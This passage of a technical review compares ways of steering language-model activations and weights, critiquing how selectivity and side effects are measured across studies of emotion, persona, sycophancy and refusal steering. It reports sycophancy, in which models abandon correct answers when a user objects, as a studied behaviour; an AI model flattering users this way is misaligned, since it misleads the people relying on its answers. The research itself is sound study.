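Successful patching may transfer something broader than the target emotion. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. He patched activations from texts with explicit emotion words into these scenes. In three models, patches from a different emotion succeeded every time, while patches from the same emotion succeeded about 88% of the time. Keeman concludes that the patch conveys only that the text is emotional, and that the model identifies the specific emotion from the scene.

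This depends on how success is defined. The main discussion treats it as identifying the scene's own emotion more accurately, but elsewhere the paper defines it as moving the answer towards the emotion of the patched text. Under the second definition, perfect success with a different emotion would mean that the patch *did* carry a specific emotion. The samples were also small, with 17 pairs of different emotions and 8 of the same emotion.

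His ablations are easier to interpret. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, removing the attention output of any one of 12 layers lowered accuracy on the scenes by more than 20%. Only one layer in Llama-3-8B had this effect, and none in Gemma-2-9B did. Larger models may therefore have more redundant ways to recognise emotion, which would make a small set of necessary components harder to find.

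Studies of speech and vision-language models give some support to the idea that emotions share components whose signals differ by emotion. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) found 13 components common to the circuits for anger, happiness and sadness. These shared components recovered 79% to 86% of the full circuit's effect on an internal emotion measure, and the remaining, emotion-specific components recovered 58% to 59%. The shares sum to more than 100%, so the two groups' effects overlap. Replacing the shared components' activations with those for another emotion weakened the target emotion in 47 of 48 cases, so a shared component can carry a different signal for each emotion. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly found that heads late in the network served the whole range of emotions.

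The method of strengthening neurons also matters. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) multiplies their activations, which can amplify an existing emotion signal but cannot switch on a neuron whose activation is zero. Wang and colleagues add a fixed amount instead, which can switch on such a neuron.

A few of these studies measure effects on other emotions. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, report that switching off one emotion's neurons in three speech models mainly harmed recognition of that emotion. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that suppressing the fear neurons in a vision-language model lowered recall for fear (the share of fear examples the model recognised) by 12.9 percentage points, and recall for the other three classes by only 0.5 points on average.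 Its specificity index of 27 matches the ratio of these two changes before rounding. The test had 280 examples, and the figures fit 70 per class, with nine fewer fear examples recognised and one fewer across the other classes combined, so one more error outside the fear class would have halved the index.

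## How selectivity is measured

Selectivity is the ratio of wanted to unwanted change. Measuring it at a single intervention strength, as with the specificity index for the fear neurons, can mislead because the damage from steering doesn't usually grow in proportion to its effect.

Suppose edit A raises empathy by 20 points and lowers coherence by 5, while edit B raises empathy by 30 and lowers coherence by 15. A gains 4 points of empathy for each point of coherence lost, and B gains only 2. These figures don't establish which edit is more selective, because B is also steering more strongly. If B were turned down until it raised empathy by 20 points, it might lower coherence by 6, which would make A slightly more selective rather than twice as selective. It might instead lower coherence by only 3, which would make B more selective.

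Researchers need to compare edits at an equal effect on the target, or plot gain against damage at many strengths and compare the curves. Curves are more informative because they can cross. An edit to a few heads might cause less damage for a small gain but be unable to produce a large one.

Ratios are also unreliable when the damage is close to zero or negative. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 23 steering methods and baselines in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They found that weak steering sometimes raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement came from the particular direction rather than from weak disturbance in general.

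### Turning a curve into one number

Standard benchmarks can miss incoherent text, as Izawa and colleagues found, so they had a language model rate coherence directly, along with the strength of the trait. Each steering strength gives one point, a trait score $t$ and a coherence score $c$, both out of 100. For a set of points $P$, the best trait score available when coherence must be at least $c$ is

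$$t_P(c) = \max\{\,t' : (t', c') \in P,\; c' \ge c\,\}$$

Their envelope score averages this over a range of coherence:

$$\text{Score}(P) = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - \tau}\int_{\tau}^{c_{\max}} t_P(c)\,dc$$

The floor $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable coherence, set at 80. The ceiling $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that every method in the comparison reaches.

For example, an intervention might have trait and coherence scores of (40, 90), (60, 84) and (80, 70) at three strengths, with a coherence floor of 80 and a ceiling of 90. The strongest setting is excluded because its coherence is below the floor. The best available trait score is 60 for coherence requirements between 80 and 84, and 40 for those between 84 and 90. The score is the average over the whole range, $(4 \times 60 + 6 \times 40)/10 = 48$.

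Because the methods share a ceiling, adding an unrelated method can reverse the order of two others. A rival method with a single point at (50, 90) would score 50 and beat the original method. If a third method's coherence never exceeds 86, including it lowers the ceiling to 86. The original method's score then rises to $(4 \times 60 + 2 \times 40)/6 = 53$, while the rival's stays at 50. A claim based on this score is safer if it holds for several floors and ceilings.

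The score also takes a maximum over noisy points, so a method tested at more strengths is more likely to score high by chance. Izawa and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging five runs. One of their six personas has fabricating information as its target trait, and the coherence rating penalises hallucination, so success on that target partly counts as damage.

### Controls

Even a complete curve doesn't explain why one edit did better than another. A claim that choosing the right site made an edit selective needs at least these controls:

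| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| A random direction of equal size at the same site | Any push that large would have had the effect |
| The same number of random components | Any few heads or neurons would have worked as well |
| The complement, meaning everything except the chosen components | The rest of the network would have worked as well |
| Matched dose | One edit was simply larger |
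| A tuned baseline | The rival edit lost because of a poor layer or strength |
| Held-out prompts | The components or the strength suit only the prompts used to choose them |

A direction drawn uniformly at random is a weak control. Shafran and Geva found that the output responds to few directions, so only about a tenth of a random vector's length would lie along them. Yang and colleagues use a stricter control, shuffling the labels on the training texts and taking the difference in mean activations between the two resulting groups. This vector lies among directions in which activations actually vary, but has no systematic connection to the concept.

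Random components should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, because steering works much better in some layers than in others. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also compare their heads with heads picked by probes, to test whether the causal search improves on a method that takes less compute. They average success over 12 shares of heads and 10 steering strengths, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting. However, one of the 12 shares is 100%, at which every method steers the same heads, so the average slightly understates the differences between methods.

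Matching the dose between single-layer and all-layer edits is difficult. A single-layer push large enough to match may break the model, and all-layer pushes shrunk to match may be too weak to have any effect. Testing both versions shows whether the result depends on which edit is adjusted.

The total also depends on direction. Twelve pushes of size 1 add up to 12 if they all point the same way, but only to $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ if they are at right angles to one another. For a head edit, the relevant size is the vector's length after projection by $W_O$, which can stretch or shrink the vector.

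Comparing edits at equal dose tests something different from comparing them at equal effect. If a head edit produces the same empathy as a stream edit with less damage, it is more selective, even if its dose was smaller. The smaller dose may be part of the reason it does less damage. Doses need to match when someone compares two edits at fixed strengths and attributes the difference to where they were applied, as in a comparison between editing one layer and editing all 32.

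Tuning matters as much for the baseline as for the new method, so both edits should get a similar search over layers and strengths, using prompts that aren't in the final test.

### Changing one fact and leaving the others

Patching experiments allow a particularly clear test of selectivity. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from entities that each have several attributes, such as cities with a country, a language and a continent. The experimenter takes the part of the activation for "Paris" that is thought to hold the continent and replaces it with the value from "Tokyo". If the intervention works and is selective, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

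The *cause* score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new entity's value. The *isolation* score is the share in which the other attributes keep their original values. The final score is the average of the two. Separate test sets contain new entities and new prompt wordings. The table gives results for Llama2-7B, where every method intervenes on the residual stream at the entity's last token.

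| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from an adversarially trained probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same search, also trained for isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an edit that did nothing would score about 50% overall. The benchmark generally keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, so such an edit would score about 0% for cause and 100% for isolation. The probe and the sparse autoencoder do no better than this baseline, and the best method beats it by 10 to 16 points. Much of that method's lead over ordinary distributed alignment search comes from training directly against side effects. Larger edits generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation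 score, which is the same trade-off as in steering.

All five supervised methods failed to separate the same pairs of attributes. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and latitude and longitude changed together. Because the methods shared these failures, the limit seems to come from the model's representations at this site. If empathy and lack of task focus were entangled in the same way, choosing a better direction there wouldn't separate them.

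The benchmark also counts some sensible changes as failures. If an intervention changes the country of Paris to Japan, the model should also place Paris in Asia, but the intervention gets a higher isolation score if the model still places it in Europe. Steering has the same difficulty, because a more empathic reply will probably ask more questions and offer less technical detail, and the experimenter has to decide whether these changes are side effects or part of empathy.

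### Concepts in open-ended text

For steering, the most widely used benchmark is that of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 models and steered the models while they answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

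$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with a score of 0 if any of the three is 0. To avoid rewarding a lucky strength, Wu and colleagues choose each method's strength on half of the instructions and test it on the other half.

A method can't get a high harmonic mean by producing fluent text without the concept, or the concept without fluent text. But the harmonic mean doesn't measure selectivity, because it combines gain and damage in one score. Concept, instruction and fluency ratings of (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) both give 1.5, although the first answer expresses the concept fully but drifts from the question, while the second expresses it faintly with no loss of relevance or fluency. The instruction rating also covers only the topic, so a completely wrong answer can get the top rating.

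Prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning came next. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but was much weaker at steering. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

Yang and colleagues keep the three ratings and also measure eleven side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, and refusals of harmless requests. For each one, they compute the loss relative to the unsteered model as a share of the scale. They then average the eleven losses and plot the average against concept expression at every steering strength.

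In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. Yang and colleagues reweighted the eleven measures at random a million times, and in at least 99.8% of draws no method beat prompting on both effect and damage. The share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one when a few measures carried most of the weight.

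Prompting has an advantage on this task because the concepts are often topics, and a prompt can tell the model to mention them. The result may not carry over to a trait like empathy. Prompting also has no strength setting, and some steering methods can reach higher concept scores if the user accepts the damage.

The table shows changes on Gemma-2-2B for 50 concepts, each method at its best overall strength. All ratings are out of 2.

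| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA (small added matrices) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Learned steering, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Learned steering, layer 20 only | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means, layer 20 only | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

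The two learned methods, one editing only layer 20 and the other editing all layers, both fit a direction and a gate that varies its strength from token to token. In English, the all-layer version gained more of the concept and lost less of everything else, so the two can be ranked without matching their strengths. This is evidence against confining an edit to one layer. But layer 20 is more than three quarters of the way through this model and may be a bad choice, and the all-layer version has the advantage of fitting a push to every layer.

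One of the 23 methods, AUSteer, steers a few units chosen for how well they discriminate the concept. It improved the overall score on Gemma-2-2B by less than 0.1. That is a poor result for component-level intervention, but AUSteer doesn't select units by their causal effect, and the benchmark includes no method that selects heads by patching.

The last column shows why tests on held-out prompts should measure damage as well as the target concept. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, most methods produced the concept about as well as in English, but relevance fell further than in English for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency for 9. With difference-in-means, relevance fell more than twice as much as in English.

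The judge is another source of uncertainty. In Wu and colleagues' validation, it agreed with human raters on these scales about as well as they agreed with one another, but both correlations were only moderate (0.58 and 0.57, respectively).

### When steering one behaviour shifts another

Fluent, relevant text can still come from a model that has become more sycophantic or more biased. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and tested them on 18 datasets. With $y_d$ for the original score on dataset $d$ and $y'_d$ for the steered score, both between 0 and 1, they define

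$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

where $T$ contains the target datasets and $O$ the others. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Entanglement is the typical size of a change elsewhere, in either direction. If steering raises one off-target score by 0.2 and lowers another by 0.2, entanglement is 0.2, while an average loss like Yang and colleagues' would be zero. Entanglement therefore measures how much else changed, and the average loss measures whether the changes were harmful on balance.

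The selectivity ratio divides effectiveness by entanglement, so a method with little effect can still score highly if its entanglement is much smaller. One method reached 8.4 for reducing bias in Qwen-2.5-7B, among the highest ratios in the study, largely because it changed so little. No bias intervention achieved even 20% of the possible improvement.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy and claiming human traits were affected most, with losses of up to 76%, while reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. None of these experiments steered empathy, but the pattern suggests testing whether an empathy edit changes sycophancy before testing whether it changes arithmetic performance.

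Siu and colleagues also tried to limit entanglement. Their standard procedure rejects any combination of layer and steering strength that changes the model's next-token predictions too much on harmless prompts. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resemble the target kept refusal steering just as effective, with much less entanglement. This worked badly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the vector was applied too often.

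One of their methods adds its vector only at the tokens after the instruction, which they suggest should narrow its effects. Another also works at one layer but adds its vector at every token. The token-limited method had the better ratio in only four of nine combinations of model and target, so restricting the tokens gave no consistent advantage. However, the two methods also compute their vectors differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token position.

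A good setting may also fail when conditions change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) fixes one setting per method and tests control, preserved abilities and robustness under stress without retuning. This is closer to deployment conditions than a curve of results across strengths, which lets the experimenter pick a different strength for each test.

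## Steering heads compared with steering the residual stream

Izawa and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether steering heads does less damage than steering the residual stream. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate, and "loser", which expects every effort to fail. For each persona, they wrote five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair to encourage the trait and one to discourage it. They derived the steering vectors from the models' answers to 20 questions under all ten prompts, then tested the steering on 20 new questions.

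GPT-4.1-mini rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Three people who compared pairs of replies agreed with its ratings about 92% of the time. However, every pair in the coherence check had one reply that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30. The envelope score used for the comparison counts only coherence of 80 or more, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4.1-mini can reliably rank replies within that range.

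### Incoherent text that MMLU and perplexity missed

Izawa and colleagues first steered the residual stream alone, at layers that an earlier study of persona vectors had recommended. Coherence fell when they suppressed a trait too strongly, but it fell sooner and faster when they amplified one. In one example, they steered the model towards a humorous persona as it explained how to recycle household items. The reply scored 78 for coherence without steering, 46 at a strength of 1 and 11 at a strength of 1.5. At 2.5 it scored 0.3 and consisted largely of the word "like", though it still scored 56 for humour.

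MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the unsteered model, was also a poor guide to coherence. In Qwen it worsened about equally in both directions, although coherence suffered much more in one. In Llama it followed coherence more closely.

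MMLU's format probably explains its failure. Izawa and colleagues steer only the tokens of the response, and an MMLU-style answer can be a single letter, so little steered text comes before it. In a long reply, every steered token becomes part of the context for the next one, so small errors can build up. Perplexity has a different weakness. Repetition is easy to predict, so a reply that repeats one word can look more fluent than it is. Stable scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a steered model still writes sensibly.

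### Three heads in one layer

Izawa and colleagues looked for where a persona arises by computing its vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP block and comparing the directions across layers. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually at first, changed sharply after the attention block in layer 20 of Qwen or layer 14 of Llama, and then stayed almost constant. Activations from ordinary text showed no such sharp change in Llama and a much weaker one in Qwen. Steering the output of these attention blocks raised the trait scores substantially, while steering MLP outputs had very little effect on them.

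They then ranked the heads in that layer by their contribution to the layer's persona vector. The same three heads ranked highest for nearly every persona: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. (For hallucination in Qwen, they used three heads in layer 19 instead.) They call these *Style Modulation Heads*. The ranking involves no intervention, but steering each head separately confirmed that all three could raise the trait scores.

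To test whether the models need these heads, Izawa and colleagues set the output of high-ranking heads to zero under system prompts that instructed the model to show the trait. In Qwen, they started with heads in layer 20, then added heads from layer 15 and then layer 19. The trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads did not reduce the trait. IFEval scores stayed stable when the ablation covered layers 20 and 15, which suggests that they fell once it included layer 19. In Llama, a similar ablation did not reduce coherence, MMLU or IFEval scores.

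The stable coherence is more informative than the stable MMLU score, given how much MMLU can miss. But the full ablation covered heads in three layers, so it is better evidence that a small set of heads governs personas than that three heads do so on their own. The trait also came from the system prompt in every case, so the heads may carry the model's response to a style instruction, and a persona acquired through training might not depend on them.

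### Same layer, different vectors

Izawa and colleagues compared five sites: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the summed output of the layer's heads, the three chosen heads, and those heads plus one or two whose vectors point the opposite way. They had hoped that including the opposing heads would preserve coherence.

They list a single layer for each model and persona, so all five sites appear to lie in the same layer. This means depth can't explain the differences. But they chose the layer because steering its attention output worked well, which may disadvantage the residual stream. In Llama they compared the sites at layer 14, whereas the earlier study recommended layer 16 for the residual stream. The comparison in Qwen is fairer, because layer 20 was recommended for every persona except hallucination.

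Four of the five edits also change the stream at the same point, just after attention, because the heads add their output directly to it. These four edits differ only in the vector they add, so the experiment mainly compares vectors rather than locations.

Steering at each site was tested on amplifying a trait when the prompt discouraged it, such as with an instruction to avoid jokes, and on suppressing a trait when the prompt encouraged it. Strengths ranged from 0.5 to 10 for the wider sites and from 0.5 to 14 for the heads, whose effects grew more slowly. These ranges don't need to match, because the envelope score compares the sites over the same range of coherence.

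The three heads scored best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Izawa and colleagues also report a more conservative score, based on the lower envelope of the points. The table shows this score averaged over the six personas. Higher scores are better throughout, including for suppression.

| Source of the vector | Qwen, amplify | Qwen, suppress | Llama, amplify | Llama, suppress |
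|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 24 | 72 | 25 | 49 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29 | 79 | 31 | 63 |
| All heads in the layer | 31 | 76 | 25 | 71 |
| Three chosen heads | 39 | 88 | 36 | 92 |
| Chosen heads plus opposing heads | 28 | 77 | 18 | 61 |

On this version, the three heads were best at suppressing every persona in both models, which is the strongest evidence in the study. The evidence for amplifying traits with them is weaker, especially in Llama, where most of the advantage comes from humour. Without humour, the heads average 34 and the residual stream after attention averages 33. No site scored as high as 7 for evil in either model while keeping the text coherent. Steering at almost any site easily produced passionate replies.

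The results only partly support Izawa and colleagues' explanation that the residual stream brings in noise from earlier layers. If that noise were the main problem, a vector from the layer's own attention output should do better than one from the residual stream, but it did so in just 12 of the 24 conditions. Leaving out the other heads in the same layer did make a consistent difference.

### Where the residual stream did better

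The three exceptions in Llama all involved amplifying a harmful trait, namely evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Steering the residual stream after attention scored highest for all three, and steering the chosen heads came second. The gap was large for hallucination, at 56 to 39. On the conservative version of the score, steering the heads scored slightly higher for evil and sycophancy but still lower for hallucination, where successful steering partly counts as incoherence.

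Steering the residual stream also had some advantages on standard benchmarks. When Izawa and colleagues suppressed traits, steering the heads preserved MMLU, IFEval and perplexity best. When they amplified harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval scores less, though it did not do better on perplexity. They limit this exception to harmful personas in their main discussion, but describe it as the general pattern for amplification in the captions to their full results. The choice of site can therefore depend on which side effect matters more, since steering the heads often preserves coherence better, while steering the stream can preserve benchmark accuracy better.

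They suggest that harmful replies depend on circuits that overlap with reasoning and instruction-following. This is possible, but they don't trace those circuits.

Persona heads seem to be less concentrated in larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the attention output worked at six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its network for each token, it worked at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer varied with the trait. Both models had heads that contributed strongly to several personas, but in Qwen3 a head's contribution did not fully predict how well it steered. Gemma stayed coherent even when steering the whole attention output pushed the trait to its maximum, so narrower edits could not improve coherence much. Izawa and colleagues did not repeat the five-site comparison in either model, so the advantage over the residual stream is untested at these sizes.

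### Sycophancy when a user objects

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* made a second comparison, using vectors from probes. It tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. After the model answered, the user objected with a line such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became wrong after the objection.

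In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and the best MLP probe reached 97.3%. Only a small group of heads in the middle layers had highly accurate probes. The researchers steered each site away from sycophancy along its probe's direction, setting the strength separately for each site. They also steered heads and MLPs in random directions. All figures in the table are percentages.

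| Method | Gemma: first answer correct | Gemma: second answer correct | Gemma: sycophancy | Llama: first answer correct | Llama: second answer correct | Llama: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, heads | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
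| Random direction, MLP | 54.2 | 45.1 | 42.6 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 50.0 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |

Steering heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. If the test set had 164 questions, as the percentages suggest, Llama abandoned 21 of 84 correct answers with head steering and 38 of 86 with residual-stream steering. Gemma abandoned 31 of 90 and 35 of 85, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

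The random directions change how the other rows look. In Llama, steering the residual stream seems to reduce sycophancy by 7.5 points, but random pushes to the heads or MLPs reduced it by 7 to 9. The probe directions for the residual stream and MLPs therefore achieved no more than a random disturbance did. Only the head directions clearly did better. (The study gives no result for random pushes to the residual stream itself.)

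Steering the heads doesn't seem to have reduced sycophancy by making the models stubborn, which would have led them to ignore justified objections too. Going by the same percentages, Llama corrected about 20 wrong first answers after the objection without steering, and about 18 with its heads steered. Gemma corrected more wrong answers with steering than without, which accounts for over half of the rise in the accuracy of its second answers.

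This comparison is less clean than Izawa and colleagues' because it doesn't hold the layers constant. The researchers picked the best heads from across the network but steered the residual stream at one layer at a time. Some of the heads' advantage might therefore come from spreading the intervention across layers. Steering four MLP layers instead of one lowered Llama's first-answer accuracy from 52% to 42%, but the strength at each layer stayed the same, so the total strength grew fourfold. The researchers don't report a similar test for the residual stream.

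The main side-effect measure is the accuracy of the first answer, which head steering barely changed. The study also measures how far the model's output distribution moves, but includes no ratings of text quality. In Llama, simple prompting reduced sycophancy less than head steering did, but raised first-answer accuracy by almost seven points. On MMLU questions, Llama's sycophancy fell from 64% to 58% with prompting and to 59% with head steering.

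The chosen heads attend mostly to the end of the dialogue, so the researchers suggest that their edit makes the model pay less attention to the objection. But they add the vector to a head's output after the head has computed its attention, so the edit could only redirect attention in later layers or at later tokens. They don't measure whether it does.

### Turning a steering vector into component edits

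Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, make the same objection to global steering as Izawa and colleagues, but edit the model's weights instead of its activations. They first compute a steering vector $v$ for each attention and MLP block. They then change the output weights $W$ of individual heads and neurons by

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^{\top}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v\rVert}$$

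where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the component originally writes $o$, substituting $o = Wh$ shows that it now writes

$$o + \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert}\,(\hat v \cdot o)\,\hat v$$

The edit scales what the component already writes along the concept's direction, so it adds nothing when the component writes nothing in that direction. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whether or not the concept is relevant to the current token.

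The strength depends on $g$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the component's average output. With slightly changed symbols,

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - t,\,0)}{s}$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $s$ limits the overall size of the edits. If both are 0.2, a component with $g = 0.5$ gets a strength of 1.5, one with $g = 0.1$ stays unchanged, and one with $g = -0.3$ gets −0.5, which weakens its opposition to the concept. This selects components by geometry, without testing their causal effects.

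Sun, Yan and colleagues tested the method on refusing harmful requests, preferring true answers, and shortening written reasoning, using two models for each. At equal accuracy on other tasks, it beat the strongest steering baseline by an average of 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length. Of the three baselines, one steers every attention and MLP block, and two steer the residual stream at a single layer.

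The single-layer baselines may be weak. Both use a layer one third of the way through the network, with no search for a better one, whereas Sun, Yan and colleagues chose the new method's separate settings for heads, neurons and sparsity on held-out data. Even so, one baseline nearly matched the new method on refusal in Mistral-7B.

For refusal and truthfulness, they measure damage by average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. The mathematics problems require written reasoning, so they should reveal some incoherence that MMLU misses. But they don't rate coherence directly in the main comparison, and a model could solve these problems while writing worse in conversation.

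The best edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed many MLP neurons across many layers. Single-layer baselines had almost no effect on reasoning length. Component-level interventions can therefore be very broad, and their advantage over single-layer steering for reasoning length may come from editing more of the network.

### Steering single dimensions

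An even narrower intervention changes only some dimensions of a head's output. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* on one head of Llama-2-7B with a 128-dimensional output, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. The unsteered model got 70.5% right. An existing method that steers the whole head raised this to 73.7%, but steering dimension 84 alone raised it to 74.5%. Steering the four best dimensions together did better still, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

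This shows that dimensions within a head can have opposite effects, but it overstates the benefit of choosing one. Feng and colleagues tried 32 dimensions and highlighted the best, which tends to look better than it is. In their example, dimension 84 also makes "yes" more likely. Since more BoolQ answers are "yes" than "no", a bias towards "yes" could raise accuracy without improving the model's understanding.

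Their full method, AUSteer, uses pairs of correct and incorrect answers. For each dimension, it counts how often the activation is higher for the correct answer, and ranks dimensions by how consistent the difference is. It then rescales up to 100 of them:

$$\hat x = x\,(1 + \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \pm\,a\,r$$

Here $r$ is the share of pairs that agree on the direction and $a$ is an overall strength. The sign is positive if the activation is usually higher for correct answers, and negative otherwise.

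The method edits few activations but changes them greatly. The best values of $a$ ranged from 8 to 100. With $a = 50$ and $r = 0.9$, an activation is multiplied by 46 or −44. Feng and colleagues write that scaling preserves an activation's sign, but at these strengths every negative $\gamma$ reverses it. Scaling can also move an activation in the wrong direction. If a dimension is about −1 for correct answers and −2 for incorrect ones, the method multiplies it by a large positive number because its activation is higher for correct answers, which makes it much more negative.

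The method nevertheless improved accuracy on all three main models. The table shows average accuracy on five tasks in commonsense reasoning and mathematics.

| Method | What it steers | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | 56.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| CAA | Whole residual stream | 58.5 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| ITI | Selected heads | 59.0 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
| SADI | Selected heads | 59.5 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
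| AUSteer, heads | Up to 100 dimensions | 59.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| AUSteer, MLPs | Up to 100 dimensions | 61.3 | 84.0 | 81.5 |

Among the baselines, steering chosen heads brings little or no benefit over steering the residual stream on these tasks. The two head methods differ from the residual-stream method by no more than about one point, and ITI does slightly worse than it on Qwen3. This comparison is useful because the study promotes neither approach. Feng and colleagues also searched over settings for every method, which makes the test fairer than one with an untuned baseline.

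Part of AUSteer's gain comes from scaling activations instead of adding a fixed vector to them. When Feng and colleagues kept the same selection procedure for Gemma's MLPs but added a fixed vector, average accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.1%, less than a point above residual-stream steering. The selection also matters, since random dimensions reached 79.1%.

They also argue that steering more dimensions is harmful. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions to 73.2% with 500. With 1,000 it was 70.8%, the same as without steering. But ordinary residual-stream steering changes all 4,096 dimensions of a layer and scored 75.2% there. The decline therefore seems specific to AUSteer's scaling rule, which may stop working when applied to too many dimensions.

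Most of these results measure only the task the method was meant to improve, so they provide little evidence about selectivity. Three annotators also rated the quality of open-ended replies out of 5, and AUSteer scored between 0.1 and 0.2 points higher than SADI. But on the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, AUSteer barely improved the overall score when the aim was to express a concept in text. Picking the right answer and expressing a trait may need different edits.

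### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse-autoencoder feature is narrower than a head in a different sense, because it is meant to isolate one concept. It corresponds to a direction in the activation rather than to a component. Feng and colleagues include STA, which selects such features from contrasting examples and builds a steering vector from them. This can make the vector purer, but STA still adds it to the whole residual stream, so the edit isn't confined to fewer parts of the network.

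In results from one model, Gemma-2-9B, STA had only small advantages. Its average accuracy was 81.9%, above the 81.1% for ordinary residual-stream steering but below the 84.0% for AUSteer on MLPs. It had the highest score for avoiding toxic text, 99.3%, but ordinary steering already scored 98.8%, which left little room to improve. Annotators rated its text highest in quality among the three methods they compared, at 4.4 out of 5, with AUSteer at 4.3 and SADI at 4.2.

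Such features steered poorly in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and much of the disagreement may come from how researchers selected the features. The benchmark took its concepts from feature labels, while STA starts from examples of the desired behaviour. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that features steer well if researchers select the right ones, which fits both results.

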